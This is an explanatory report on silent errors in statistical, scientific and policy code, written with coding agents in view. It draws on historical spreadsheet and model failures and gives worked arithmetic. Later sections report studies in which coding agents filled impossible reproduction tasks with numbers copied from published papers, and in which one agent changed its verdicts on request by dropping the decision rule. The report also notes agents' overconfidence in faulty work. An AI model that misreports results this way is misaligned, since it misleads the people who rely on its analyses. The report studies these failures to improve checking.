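# Checking AI-written code in statistical, scientific and policy models

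## Quantitative models, coding agents and what checking means

A quantitative model is a set of formulas and rules that turns data into numbers. A finance ministry uses one to estimate how much a tax change will raise. A statistical office uses one to remove seasonal variation from unemployment figures, and a health service may use one to estimate how many beds it will need next week. Nearly all such models are computer programs. An analyst starts with a question and chooses the data and formulas to answer it. The analyst then writes code that loads and cleans the data, applies the formulas and prints a result, which others usually act on without reading the code.

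Coding agents are writing a growing share of code. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs it, reads the output and revises until the task appears done. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, respondents reported that agents had fully generated about 47% of the code they produced in the previous month. The share was similar among those who work mainly in Python, the usual language of data analysis. Other figures differ a lot, mostly because they count different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share inside that company, which makes the Claude models, above 80% as of May 2026. Amplifying (2026), which runs an index of coding agents, found visible signs of an agent on 17.8% of 1,990 recent code changes proposed publicly on GitHub, but this method misses unlabelled AI-written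 code. None of these sources reports a separate figure for statistical or policy code, and the Python figure is probably the closest available.

When such code contains a mistake, a crash is better than a silent error because everyone can see it. A silent error is a mistake in code or data handling that lets the program finish normally and return a plausible but wrong result. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) gives examples from programs that fetch figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, such as returning total population when the question needed the labour force, or GDP at current prices when it needed GDP adjusted for inflation.

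### A forecast with four faults

Suppose a health service asks a coding agent for a script that forecasts next week's hospital admissions from daily counts of new cases. The script prints a central forecast and a risk range around it. The service opens an extra ward if either the forecast or the top of the range passes 500 beds.

The example is invented, but the task is realistic. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes AI-written programs that forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations across the United States. The best program had an average error score of 26 (lower is better), compared with 29 for the official forecast, which combines the work of many teams.

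The admissions script runs without complaint and contains four faults:

1. Some sites file no count on some days, and the reporting system enters 99 for those days. The script reads each 99 as ninety-nine real cases.
2. One table spells a region "North-East" and another spells it "North East". When the script joins the two tables by name it keeps only the rows that match, so the region vanishes, and 8% of all cases vanish with it.
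3. To smooth the daily counts, the script replaces each day's figure with the average of the seven days centred on it. Three of those seven days lie in the future. In old data they exist; on the morning of a real forecast they do not.
4. The forecasting function expects a standard deviation, which here is 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. The script passes the variance, which is the square of that, 0.04. The function accepts any positive number, and the risk range comes out much too narrow.

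The missing days and the lost region need only arithmetic. Take a site that averages 20 cases a day and fails to report one day in twenty. On 95% of days the script reads a true count and on 5% it reads 99, so the average it works with is

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 99 = 19 + 4.95 = 23.95,

which is almost 20% too high. More generally, if a site misses a share p of its days and truly averages m cases, the relative error is p × (99/m − 1). The same reporting habit therefore does very different damage in different places. At a small site with 5 cases a day the average comes out 94% too high. At a site with 99 a day there is no error at all, and at a big one with 200 a day the average is 2.5% too low.

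Losing the region has the opposite effect, multiplying the national total by 0.92. If every site resembles the one with 20 cases a day, the two faults together multiply the total by 1.1975 × 0.92, or about 1.10, making it about 10% too high. Someone who saw a case count 10% above expectations would probably put it down to a bad week rather than suspect a spelling mistake.

Because the errors partly cancel, correctly fixing one of them can make the answer worse. An analyst who notices the missing region and restores it moves the total from 10% too high to 20% too high, and will feel some temptation to undo the repair. The errors can also cancel almost exactly. If sites missed one day in forty-five, the national total would be right to within a tenth of a percent, even though a whole region was absent and the figure for every remaining site was wrong.

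### Verification, validation and reproducibility

"Checking the model" can mean several different jobs, and a model can pass one of them while failing the others.

Verification means checking that the code matches its specification, the statement of what it should compute. The admissions script has four faults that make it fail verification. Validation means checking that the model describes the world well enough for its use. The model could fail validation even with all four faults repaired. For example, if people started testing themselves at home and stopped reporting the results, recorded cases would fall but admissions would not. The correctly coded model would then forecast too few admissions.

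Verification needs the code, the data and a clear statement of intent, while validation needs someone who knows the disease and a comparison with what later happened. Neither can replace the other. Poor forecasts may come from a bug or from a wrong idea about how infections lead to admissions, and the forecasts alone are not enough to tell which. Good forecasts do not prove that the code is correct either, as the cancelling faults show.

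Reproducibility is a more modest property, meaning only that the same code gives the same result when run again on the same data. Without it, nobody else can investigate the result, but rerunning code also repeats its mistakes. The admissions script gives a case total that is 10% too high however many times it is run. AI systems have become very good at reproducing results. On CORE-Bench, a test in which a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results, Anthropic reports that success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the ceiling fifteen months later. A perfect reproduction would still include any error in the original analysis, such as a region lost in a join.

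### Errors and modelling choices

A modelling choice is a defensible decision on which competent analysts may differ. The health service could skip the missing days, fill each one with the average of its neighbours, or estimate it from similar sites. These options give somewhat different forecasts, but an analyst could defend any of them. Counting ninety-nine imaginary patients is an error, because nobody intended it. A rough test is to show the line of code to the person who asked for the analysis. If they defend it, it is a choice, though possibly a bad one, and if they immediately see that it is wrong, it is an error.

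Whether a centred seven-day average is correct depends on the specification, so the code alone is not enough to judge it. The average is a good choice for a chart of last winter's epidemic because it does not lag behind the peaks. In a forecast, the same line of code is an error because a forecast may use only what people know on the day they make it.

Where the specification doesn't cover a choice, there may therefore be no fact about whether the code is right. Necula gave a coding agent 30 questions about Eurostat data and scored the programs it wrote. The first version of the instructions did not state what label each entry in a ranking should carry, or whether to give units as official codes or in words. Programs that found the right figures in the right order could therefore be marked wrong for breaking a convention the agent had not been given. Necula reran the experiment with complete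 instructions and found that, in the condition where the agent could repair its programs, the incomplete instructions had lowered the agent's measured accuracy by 23.4 percentage points.

Gaps in a specification can just as easily let wrong answers through. If no document records that 99 stands for a missing day, an analyst or AI reading the data has to guess. In the same experiment, a short card listing the codes and units in each dataset prevented most of the cases in which the program selected the wrong subset of the data.

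### The coding agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. A controlling program sends the user's request to a language model, along with a list of available tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a command, such as saving a file or executing a script. If the model requests a command, the controlling program runs it, adds the output (including any error message) to the text so far, and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user, when the work counts as finished. No step checks whether the result is correct unless the user or the model adds one.

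The admissions script might come about like this. The first draft crashes because the dates arrive as text. Python prints the line number and the type of error, and the second draft converts the dates. The next run crashes because "North-East" has no entry in the other table. The good repair is to reconcile the two spellings, and the quick one is to switch to a join that discards whatever does not match. Either change removes the error message. If the model writes the quick one, the third run prints a forecast and the agent reports that the script works, although the bug fix has dropped a region from the data.

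Suppose 20% of first drafts crash, 20% run but are silently wrong, and 60% are right. A loop that stops at the first clean run retries only the drafts that crash. If each new attempt has the same odds as the first, crashes disappear, right answers rise from 60% to 75%, and silent errors rise from 20% to 25%. The user is better off on average, but all the remaining errors are silent.

Necula's counts fit this pattern. With up to two repairs allowed, all 90 programs eventually ran, but 21 of them gave wrong answers without raising an error. Fifteen of those had run on the first attempt, so the repair loop never changed them, and the other six were among the 20 programs it repaired. The error messages seem to have contributed little. When Necula withheld them and sent the original request again after a failure, the number of correct answers was the same.

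Letting the loop continue after a test catches a wrong answer helps somewhat. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, ran generated programs against benchmark tests, so that a wrong answer produced an error message much as a crash did. The loop fixed many undefined names and syntax errors but rarely fixed faulty logic. A crash usually points to a line, whereas a failed test may show only that the answer is wrong. McAndrews used models small enough to run on a laptop. The large models that people use for real work surely repair more, but even a very capable model can repair only errors that something has exposed.

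Agents can do more than confirm that code runs without errors. They can write their own tests, and a good agent may well open the data, notice the odd scatter of 99s and look up what they mean. But the same system then supplies both the answer and the standard for judging it. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), a study of agents repairing bugs, found that passing the agent's own checks did not reliably indicate a correct fix. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a field report on eight scientific software projects, found that agents handled well-defined requests effectively but could not reliably tell whether their work was scientifically valid, and often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors. Eight projects written up by their own teams are thin evidence, though OpenAI sells one of the agents and has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

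According to OpenAI, the projects that went best had some outside standard, such as exact agreement with an existing tool or simulated data whose answers the researchers knew in advance. Computer scientists call any means of telling whether a program's output is correct a test oracle. An oracle makes the loop much more useful because it can turn a silent error into a visible failure. *Fail Loudly* (2026) applies this idea to data analysis, using software that checks individual operations as an agent carries them out. In the admissions script, one added line could compare the number of cases before and after the join and halt the program if they differ. The lost region would then cause a crash, which the agent could try to fix. The same line would not catch the problem with the variance, since 0.04 is a possible standard deviation.

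## Silent errors in past spreadsheets and models

People made silent errors long before coding agents existed, mostly in spreadsheets and in research code that one person wrote and few others read. A few became public scandals, and investigators then worked out in unusual detail what had gone wrong.

### What makes an error silent

A program makes a silent error on a given input if it finishes normally and returns a result that looks reasonable to the people who use it but differs from what the specification calls for by enough to matter. A forecast of minus 300 patients is not a silent error, because users would see that the number of patients can't be negative.

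Whether an error occurs depends on the data as well as the code. A formula that adds up rows 1 to 100 is correct until someone fills in row 101. The error is silent if the reader doesn't notice it, and a manager may accept a number that would look absurd to a specialist or to someone who hoped for a different answer.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's missing countries

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt". For 20 advanced economies, they sorted each year from 1946 to 2009 into one of four groups by the size of the country's public debt. Average growth was between about 3% and 4% a year in the three groups with debt below 90% of GDP. Above 90%, it was −0.1%. Politicians who wanted to cut deficits relied heavily on this result. It was the only evidence on the effects of high debt in the budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed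 in 2013.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly tried and failed to reproduce the figures. His professors assumed at first that the mistake was his. One of them, Robert Pollin, recalled in the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) that it took about a month of pushing before he believed his student. The data Reinhart and Rogoff had put online did not show which years and methods they had used, so Herndon asked them for the working spreadsheet. He received it on 4 April 2013, and eleven days later he and his professors posted their critique, by which time the error had lasted about three years.

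In Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, the formula for average growth covered rows 30 to 44, but the countries filled rows 30 to 49. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) lists the five omitted countries as Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. In the high-debt group, only omitting Belgium made any difference. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% of GDP in this period, and Reinhart and Rogoff had already excluded the years when Australia and Canada had debt above that level. Belgium had debt above 90% of GDP for 25 years, during which its growth averaged 2.6%.

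The effect is easy to check by hand because the spreadsheet took one average per country and then averaged those. The seven countries left in the high-debt group were Greece (2.9%), Ireland (2.4%), Italy (1.0%), Japan (0.7%), the United Kingdom (2.4%), the United States (−2.0%) and New Zealand (−7.6%). They add up to −0.2, and dividing by seven gives roughly zero. Adding Belgium's 2.6 brings the sum to 2.4, and dividing by eight gives 0.3, so the wrong row range lowered the answer by 0.3 percentage points. Someone also miscopied New Zealand's figure as −7.9, which brought the seven-country average down to −0.1.

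But Herndon and colleagues put the correct figure at 2.2%, so the spreadsheet mistakes explain only a small part of the gap. Most of it comes from omitted years and from the way countries were weighted. The calculation left out some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, all of them years of high debt. In the four missing years, New Zealand's economy grew by 7.7% and 11.9%, shrank by 9.9%, and grew by 10.8%. Without them, the country's only year in the high-debt group was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Because each country counted equally, that one year had as much weight as 19 British years.

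Herndon and colleagues recalculated average growth in the high-debt group with each combination of these features:

| Features of the original calculation kept | Average growth |
|---|---|
| None (all data, every year counts equally) | 2.2% |
| Wrong row range | 1.9% |
| Omitted years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country | 1.9% |
| Wrong row range and omitted years | 1.7% |
| Wrong row range and equal weight per country | 1.4% |
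| Omitted years and equal weight per country | 0.3% |
| All of the above | 0.0% |
| All of the above, plus the copying slip | −0.1% |

The omitted years and the weighting each lower the result by 0.3 points on their own, but together they lower it by 1.9. The omissions leave New Zealand with only one year, a very bad one, and the weighting makes that year an eighth of the average. Because the features' effects depend on each other, there is no single correct figure for each one's contribution. A reasonable approach is to introduce the three features in each of the six possible orders and average the effect of each. That attributes about 0.3 points, a seventh of the total, to the row range (the famous Excel mistake), 0.9 to the omitted years and 1.0 to the weighting.

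Reinhart and Rogoff immediately admitted that the row range was a mistake. They defended the weighting, which is a modelling choice, though a questionable one. Even Herndon and colleagues allow that successive years in one country are not independent evidence, so 19 British years may deserve less than 19 times the weight of one New Zealand year. The omitted years are harder to classify. The paper did not mention them, so readers could not evaluate the choice, and its effect on them was much like that of a silent error. Part of the original finding survived the correction, as growth was still a percentage point lower in the high-debt group than in the group with the next-highest debt (2.2% against 3.2%).

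### JPMorgan's risk figure

Value at risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. At the level JPMorgan Chase reported, losses should exceed the figure on about five trading days in a hundred. Banks set limits on it, so a trading desk with a high value at risk may have to sell.

In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office exceeded its $95 million limit on value at risk. The division held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are in effect bets on whether companies will repay their debts. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), managers raised the limit for a few days while the bank hurried to approve a new model that the division had built. For 27 January, the new model estimated the division's value at risk at $66 million, half the old model's estimate of $132 million.

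The new model ran on spreadsheets that its developer filled in by hand. To measure how much market rates moved, one formula was meant to take the change in a rate and divide it by the average of the old and new values. Kwak (2013), in *The Importance of Excel*, quotes the bank's internal investigation, which found that the formula divided by their sum instead. If a is the old rate and b the new one, the developer intended

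(b − a) / ((a + b)/2)

and the spreadsheet computed

(b − a) / (a + b),

which is always exactly half as large. A rise from 100 to 120 should count as 18.2%, but the spreadsheet recorded 9.1%. Markets therefore looked about half as volatile as they were.

The match between this factor of two and the halving of the risk figure may be a coincidence, because the new model also used a different method and had other faults. It gave some rarely traded assets the same price from one day to the next, for example, which also made them look less volatile. The investigation found only that the formula "likely" halved the volatility and lowered the value at risk.

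The bank had several chances to catch the problem. The developer, Patrick Hagan, had written that he expected his method to give higher figures than the old one, but it gave a figure half as large. The bank's model reviewers described the manual spreadsheets as "error prone" and approved them anyway. The bank would normally have run the old and new models side by side for several months, but it skipped this step. Hagan told the Senate investigators that he did not detect the faulty results until April or May. By then the portfolio was losing large sums, and the bank withdrew the model in May. Its reviewers found the faulty formula when they re-examined the model after the losses.

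Kwak argues that the direction of the error helped to hide it. If the spreadsheet had doubled the apparent risk, the traders would have had to shrink their positions and somebody would have gone through the formulas. Halving it gave everyone involved what they wanted. The bank's response to another of its models supports his argument. In late February, that model projected that the division could lose $6.3 billion over a year in very bad conditions, and a senior risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". Losses eventually exceeded $6.2 billion, according to *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter to bank regulators from the chair of the Senate subcommittee that investigated the trades. The two numbers are close partly by luck, since a worst-case estimate is not a forecast. Still, the projection was useful but unwelcome, and staff rejected it in the same office that accepted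 the spreadsheet's mistakenly low risk figure.

The Senate investigators attributed the loss to more than the spreadsheet error, though other accounts often blame the spreadsheet alone. One example is the podcast Dear Analyst's *Breaking down an Excel error that led to a $6.2B loss* (2020). The investigators concluded that the portfolio could not have tripled in size, from $51 billion to $157 billion, without the new model. But the bank also kept its old limit of $95 million when it adopted that model, which gave much lower figures, despite a recommendation to cut the limit to $70 million. Earlier, when the old model correctly showed a breach in January, managers raised the limit in response. A correct spreadsheet would have given them another warning, but they might have ignored that too.

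### Rail bids, lost cases and a mirror image

In 2012 the UK's Department for Transport held a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. Each bidder had to offer a sum, called a subordinated loan facility, that it would forfeit if it walked away from the contract. Riskier bids needed larger facilities. According to the UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*, the department left out inflation when it calculated their size. The effect of such an omission grows with time. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, a loss of £100 million in today's money becomes £128 million after ten years, and a facility of £100 million falls 22% short.

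The figures in the calculation were easy to confuse. An appendix to the report of the Laidlaw Inquiry, which the government set up afterwards, identifies three different figures for how strongly fare revenue follows GDP. The bid adjustment used 1.8, meaning revenue rises 1.8% when GDP rises 1%. The department's model used 1.4, and the franchise agreement had a related factor of 1.25.

The errors came to light only after the department had chosen FirstGroup as the winner, when the losing bidder, Virgin, took legal action and officials had to prepare a defence of their calculations. The department cancelled the competition on 3 October. BBC News' *West Coast Main Line fiasco 'to cost taxpayer'* (2012) puts the cost at £40 million to reimburse the bidders and £8.9 million for staff, advisers, lawyers and reviews. The size of the error in the guarantees is less clear. The National Audit Office's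 *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) criticises the department's quality assurance but does not state how large the guarantees should have been.

Only part of this case was a silent error. The missing inflation was one, because the calculation ran and gave usable amounts. But officials also knew that their process for setting the guarantees lacked transparency. Local Government Lawyer reports that the inquiry found they accepted the risk of a legal challenge and carried on. That was a bad decision, which no test of the spreadsheet would have prevented. The affair later led the government to tighten its rules on checking models.

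England's missing COVID-19 cases are a much purer example of a silent error. In autumn 2020 Public Health England received positive test results from laboratories as text files and loaded them into Excel templates in an old format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Each case took up several rows, and once a file outgrew the template, the process dropped the rows that did not fit. Between 25 September and 2 October the daily totals missed 15,841 cases. The published totals, about 7,000 a day, made the epidemic appear to be levelling off.

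The same process had worked while cases were few, but it failed as the epidemic grew, and the faster cases rose, the more of them it lost. The agency found the fault after about a week. The people concerned had received their own results, but contact tracers had not received their names. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber later found that infections and deaths rose more in areas with more delayed cases. Comparing the number of records received with the number loaded would have exposed the problem on the first day.

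An error by Geoffrey Chang, a biologist at the Scripps Research Institute in California, lasted far longer. Chang used X-ray crystallography, which works out a protein's shape from how its crystals scatter X-rays. Part of the calculation relies on small differences between paired measurements. If a program reverses the sign of every difference, the calculation still runs, but it produces a mirror image of the true map of the protein. A program in Chang's laboratory did this by swapping two columns of data. His group fitted a protein to the reversed map and published the structure in *Science* in 2001. It later used the same program for several more structures.

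In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher, in Zurich, published the structure of a closely related protein, and it looked very different. Chang went back to his data and found the swapped columns, and that December his group withdrew five papers. The wrong structure had seemed plausible for five years, and Greg Miller reported in *Science* that biochemists whose experiments contradicted it had struggled to get their papers accepted.

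### CovidSim

CovidSim is a computer simulation of how an infection spreads through homes, schools and workplaces. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London used it for a report of 16 March 2020, which projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The country went into lockdown a week later.

The code was not public at that point. In the following weeks the team released a version that software engineers had tidied, and many programmers were appalled. The original had thousands of lines of code, little documentation and few automatic tests. A random seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws in a program, so two runs with the same seed should give identical results. The critics' most serious complaint was that CovidSim gave different results in some circumstances.

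That defect did not necessarily change the conclusions. Analysts run an epidemic simulation many times and average the results. Suppose the defect adds random variation of size s to each run and also shifts every run in the same direction by an amount b. Averaging over n runs shrinks the random part to about s/√n, so a hundred runs make it ten times smaller, but b stays the same. Inconsistent output from a single seed therefore shows that something is wrong, but not whether b is zero.

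Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then ran the code and got results close to those in the March report. So did Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, who published theirs in the *BMJ*. These results make it very unlikely that Imperial's figures came from an unusual run, a copying mistake or a peculiarity of its computers. They also suggest that the inconsistent runs made little difference to the averages.

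But both groups ran Imperial's program instead of writing their own from a description of the model. A wrong formula in it would have given all three teams the same wrong answer, so the reruns showed that the results were reproducible but did not verify the code. They also could not show that the assumptions about the virus were sound. To examine that question, Edeling and colleagues (*Nature Computational Science*, 2021) varied the model's inputs within plausible ranges and found that the predicted number of deaths changed a great deal.

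The critics gave good reasons to suspect errors in CovidSim, since long, undocumented code is easy to get wrong and hard to inspect. But they did not identify a line of code that departed from the intended model and materially changed the main projections. On the public evidence, CovidSim was poorly written, but no one has demonstrated a silent error in its main results. Tidier code would have been easier to check, but it could still have been wrong. JPMorgan's faulty formula, which divided by a + b, was short and looked, if anything, cleaner than the one the developer intended.

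### How often people make such errors

Famous cases are poor evidence of how common silent errors are, because they include only errors that someone found. To estimate a rate, someone has to search a whole collection of ordinary work for errors.

Raymond Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, brought together audits in which people had gone through working spreadsheets from real organisations. About nine in ten of the spreadsheets contained at least one error. The audits used different definitions, and many of the errors were small, but such a high figure does not require careless authors. If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a spreadsheet with 200 formulas has a probability of

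1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

of containing at least one mistake. People who get 99 formulas in 100 right will still produce mostly faulty spreadsheets.

Professional scientific software has similar errors. In the early 1990s Les Hatton and Andy Roberts compared nine commercial packages that oil companies used to process seismic data, the echoes geologists use to map underground rock. The packages implemented the same published methods in the same programming language, and Hatton and Roberts gave them the same data and settings. The outputs diverged by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code involved. Some of this divergence may reflect ambiguities in the published methods that programmers could reasonably resolve differently, but Hatton traced part of it to programming errors, such as starting a count at the wrong item in a list. The companies that made the packages had test data and quality-control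 staff, and their customers used the results to decide where to drill.

The best recent evidence on research code comes from *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026), in which teams of researchers re-examined 110 papers from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. They found coding errors in about 25% of the papers (26% in economics and 16% in political science), not counting minor problems such as a missing software package. Some papers had many duplicated observations. Others mislabeled the main treatment variable, which records who received the policy or intervention under study, or used a different statistical model from the one the article described. Not all of the errors affected the papers' conclusions.

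More than 85% of the published claims in the same study were computationally reproducible, so many of the faulty programs must have reproduced their published results. Rewriting an analysis exposed more than rerunning it. In 23 cases a team recoded the analysis in different statistical software and found major differences in three cases and minor ones in ten. Some of those differences may come from the software packages rather than mistakes in the original code.

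Brodeur and colleagues think 25% is probably an underestimate, and there are good reasons to agree. Only about 30% of the papers came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned it. In the other papers, cleaning errors such as losing a region in a join or counting a 99 as ninety-nine patients would be invisible. The journals were also unusually strict, and most employ an editor to check that submitted code runs. On the other hand, the sample was not random, because the teams mostly chose their own papers from a short list, though very few said they had picked a paper because they doubted its results.

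These figures provide a baseline for AI, but the unit of comparison matters. Necula's coding agent returned silently wrong answers in 21 of 90 programs, or 23%, which looks almost the same as the rate for published papers. Each of those programs answered a single question about official statistics, whereas a paper may contain dozens of comparable steps. If a paper has 20 steps and a 25% chance of at least one error, and the steps fail independently, the error rate per step is only

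1 − 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 1.4%.

At Necula's rate, an analysis with 20 such steps would almost certainly contain an error. This comparison puts the agent at a disadvantage, because the papers had been through months of revision and review, while nobody had checked the agent's programs before Necula scored them. The human figure also counts only the errors the teams found, whereas Necula had the right answers to compare with.

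## How small errors bias results and decisions

Even if coding errors are random, they will roughly cancel out across many studies only if analysts find the ones that raise estimates as often as the ones that lower them. The JPMorgan case gives some reason to doubt that analysts do, since staff accepted a spreadsheet that made risk look low and dismissed a model that made it look high.

### An experiment with job applicants

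Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested whether people are more likely to catch an error when it gives a surprising answer. Their subjects were 1,036 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank, who took a coding test as part of their application. The applicants first read the results of six real trials of programmes that matched teaching to each pupil's level, all of which had found gains of between 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations. They then received data from an invented trial of a similar programme, covering 480 schools in two states. More than 87% of the applicants guessed in advance that it would produce a gain in the same range.

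The data contained the same trap as the admissions script. A score of 99 meant that a pupil had no score, as the data dictionary explained. Applicants who removed the 99s would find practically no effect in either state. Those who left them in would find a gain of about 0.15 standard deviations in one state and a loss of about 0.16 in the other, both statistically significant. Ferman and Finamor randomised which state each applicant analysed first, so half of those who made the mistake would first see the gain they expected, and the other half would first see a surprising loss.

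Few applicants noticed the error, whether their first result was the expected gain or an unexpected loss. The main analysis covers 788 applicants who had shown that they could run a basic regression. Among those who first saw the expected gain, 7.8% caught the error. Ferman and Finamor estimate that an unexpected loss raised the detection rate by 1.4 percentage points, to about 9.2%, a relative increase of 18%.

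The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The comparison Ferman and Finamor planned in advance used only the first state and gave an increase of 1.0 points with a standard error of 2.0, which is easily compatible with no effect. The 1.4-point estimate also uses applicants who first caught the error in the second state, an analysis they thought of only after running the experiment. The estimate's p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if surprise had no effect, is 0.051. Counting only differences in the predicted direction lowers it to 0.028. Stronger programmers caught the error more often, but there was no sign that surprise affected them less.

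The applicants, however, had no stake in whether the programme worked. Researchers often do, and Ferman and Finamor suspect that people also check results less carefully when they want them to be true. Their example is a placebo test, in which a researcher looks for an effect where there should be none. If a bug hides a real problem, the test appears to succeed, and the researcher has little reason to look further.

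### How much bias survives

Suppose that errors shift results by an amount d, equally often in the expected direction (+d) and in the unexpected direction (−d). Analysts catch expected shifts with probability p_e and unexpected ones with probability p_u. The shares that survive are 1 − p_e and 1 − p_u, so the average shift among the surviving errors is

d × [(1 − p_e) − (1 − p_u)] / [(1 − p_e) + (1 − p_u)] = d(p_u − p_e) / (2 − p_u − p_e).

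Suppose 100 studies of a programme that has no effect each contain an error, which adds 0.15 to the estimate in half of them and subtracts 0.15 in the other half. If researchers expect a gain, and catch 20% of the errors that raise the estimate and 60% of those that lower it, 40 false gains and 20 false losses remain. The average of those 60 results is 0.15 × (40 − 20)/60 = 0.05. Collecting more studies would make this average more precise but no closer to zero.

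At the detection rates in Ferman and Finamor's experiment, the surviving bias is only 0.8% of d, because nearly all errors in both directions go undetected and almost cancel. The bias can get worse as people get better at checking. Suppose analysts catch 80% of expected errors and still catch unexpected ones 18% more often, which is 94.4% of them. Of every 100 errors in each direction, 20 expected and about 6 unexpected ones remain, and the average surviving shift rises to 56% of d. Far fewer results are wrong, but most of those are wrong in the same direction. Even if the average includes the repaired studies, which have no error, the bias is ten times what it was at the experiment's detection rates.

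The bias disappears when p_e equals p_u, whether both are high or low. A mediocre check that runs on every result can therefore prevent more bias than an excellent one that analysts use only when a result surprises them. The mediocre check would still miss many errors, which scatter the results more widely.

### Whether coding agents do the same

Selective checking can persist when coding agents write the code, because a person usually still decides whether to accept the answer. Users can ask an agent to check again in one sentence, and they are probably more likely to do so when a number looks odd. If that habit raised p_u to 0.9 and left p_e at 0.1, the average surviving shift would be 0.8d.

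Agents themselves may also check expected results less strictly. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the data and code from 54 papers and set them 221 tasks, such as reproducing a particular estimate. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to report this. When given only the data and code, Claude Code did so every time and Codex 90% of the time.

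The researchers then also gave the agents the published papers and told them to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones. Overall accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.1% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex, largely because Codex abandoned fewer tasks. But on the ten impossible tasks, accuracy fell to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. When the agents failed these tasks, they filled the gaps with numbers from the papers.

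Access to the paper alone seems to have been enough to cause this in Claude Code. *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, an earlier version of the study by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, includes a condition in which the agents had the paper but no instruction to match it. Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks was 63.3%, slightly lower than with the instruction. Codex scored 90%, so the instruction probably caused most of its loss of accuracy. These figures are rough because each agent attempted only ten tasks, three times each.

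*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' estimates and conclusions separately. Newer versions of both agents tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 runs each. Seventy-three human teams had already analysed the same data, and their results were associated with the researchers' views on immigration. When the prompt gave the agents an anti-immigration view, they chose different methods but their average estimates did not shift. When the prompt explicitly told them to look for supportive findings, the share of Claude Code runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while Codex's verdicts did not flip. Claude Code's estimates were essentially unchanged, and it reached the new verdicts mostly by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict.

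The two experiments show that an expected answer can distort what agents report, which is similar to selective debugging but not the same. Unlike Ferman and Finamor's study, they did not plant an error and vary whether the wrong answer looked right.

### When a small error matters

An input error of a given size can barely change one model's output and greatly distort another's. One measure of this is sensitivity, the percentage by which the output changes when an input changes by 1%. Suppose a finance ministry expects revenue of 1,000 billion and spending of 980 billion, leaving a surplus of 20 billion. If a bug makes revenue 1% too high, the calculated surplus rises to 30 billion, an error of 50%. The sensitivity is 50 because the surplus is a small difference between two large numbers. In a report on revenue alone, the same bug would cause an error of only 1%.

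Errors also grow when a model repeatedly uses its own output as input. If an epidemic grows by 5% a day, cases multiply by 4.3 in 30 days. At 6% a day they multiply by 5.7, so overstating the daily rate by one percentage point makes the forecast 33% too high after a month. The next day's forecast would be only 1% too high, so code with this error might well pass a test of one-day forecasts.

Decisions often depend on a threshold, so the effect of an error depends on where the correct number lies. Consider only the central forecast in the admissions example, and suppose it is 10% too high. If the correct forecast is 400 beds, the script gives 440 and the decision does not change. If the correct forecast is 470, the script gives 517 and the service opens a ward it would otherwise have left closed. The error changes the decision only when the correct forecast is between about 455 and 500, so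 it could do no harm for months and then cause a bad decision in the first busy week. In science, Ferman and Finamor's p-value of 0.051 just misses the conventional cutoff of 0.05, and a tiny bug could have moved it below.

The fourth fault in the admissions script affects the tails of a forecast, meaning the unlikely but extreme outcomes. The script passes the variance, 0.04, to a function that expects the standard deviation, 0.2. Suppose the median forecast is 400 beds and the logarithm of the number needed follows a normal distribution. The distance from the median to the 500 available beds, measured in standard deviations, should be

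ln(500/400) / 0.2 = 0.223 / 0.2 = 1.12,

which gives a 13% chance that the hospital runs out of beds. The faulty script calculates

0.223 / 0.04 = 5.58,

which gives a chance of about one in 80 million.

The median is 400 in both cases, so checking only the central forecast would not reveal the error. The correct 95% range is 270 to 592 beds, and the service opens the extra ward because the upper end is above 500. The script's range is 370 to 433, so the ward stays closed. If the same forecast applied for 20 weeks, the hospital should expect to run short in two or three of them. A coverage test, which checks how often the true value falls inside the stated range, would expose the fault. A test that happened to use a standard deviation of 1 would pass despite the fault, because 1 squared is still 1.

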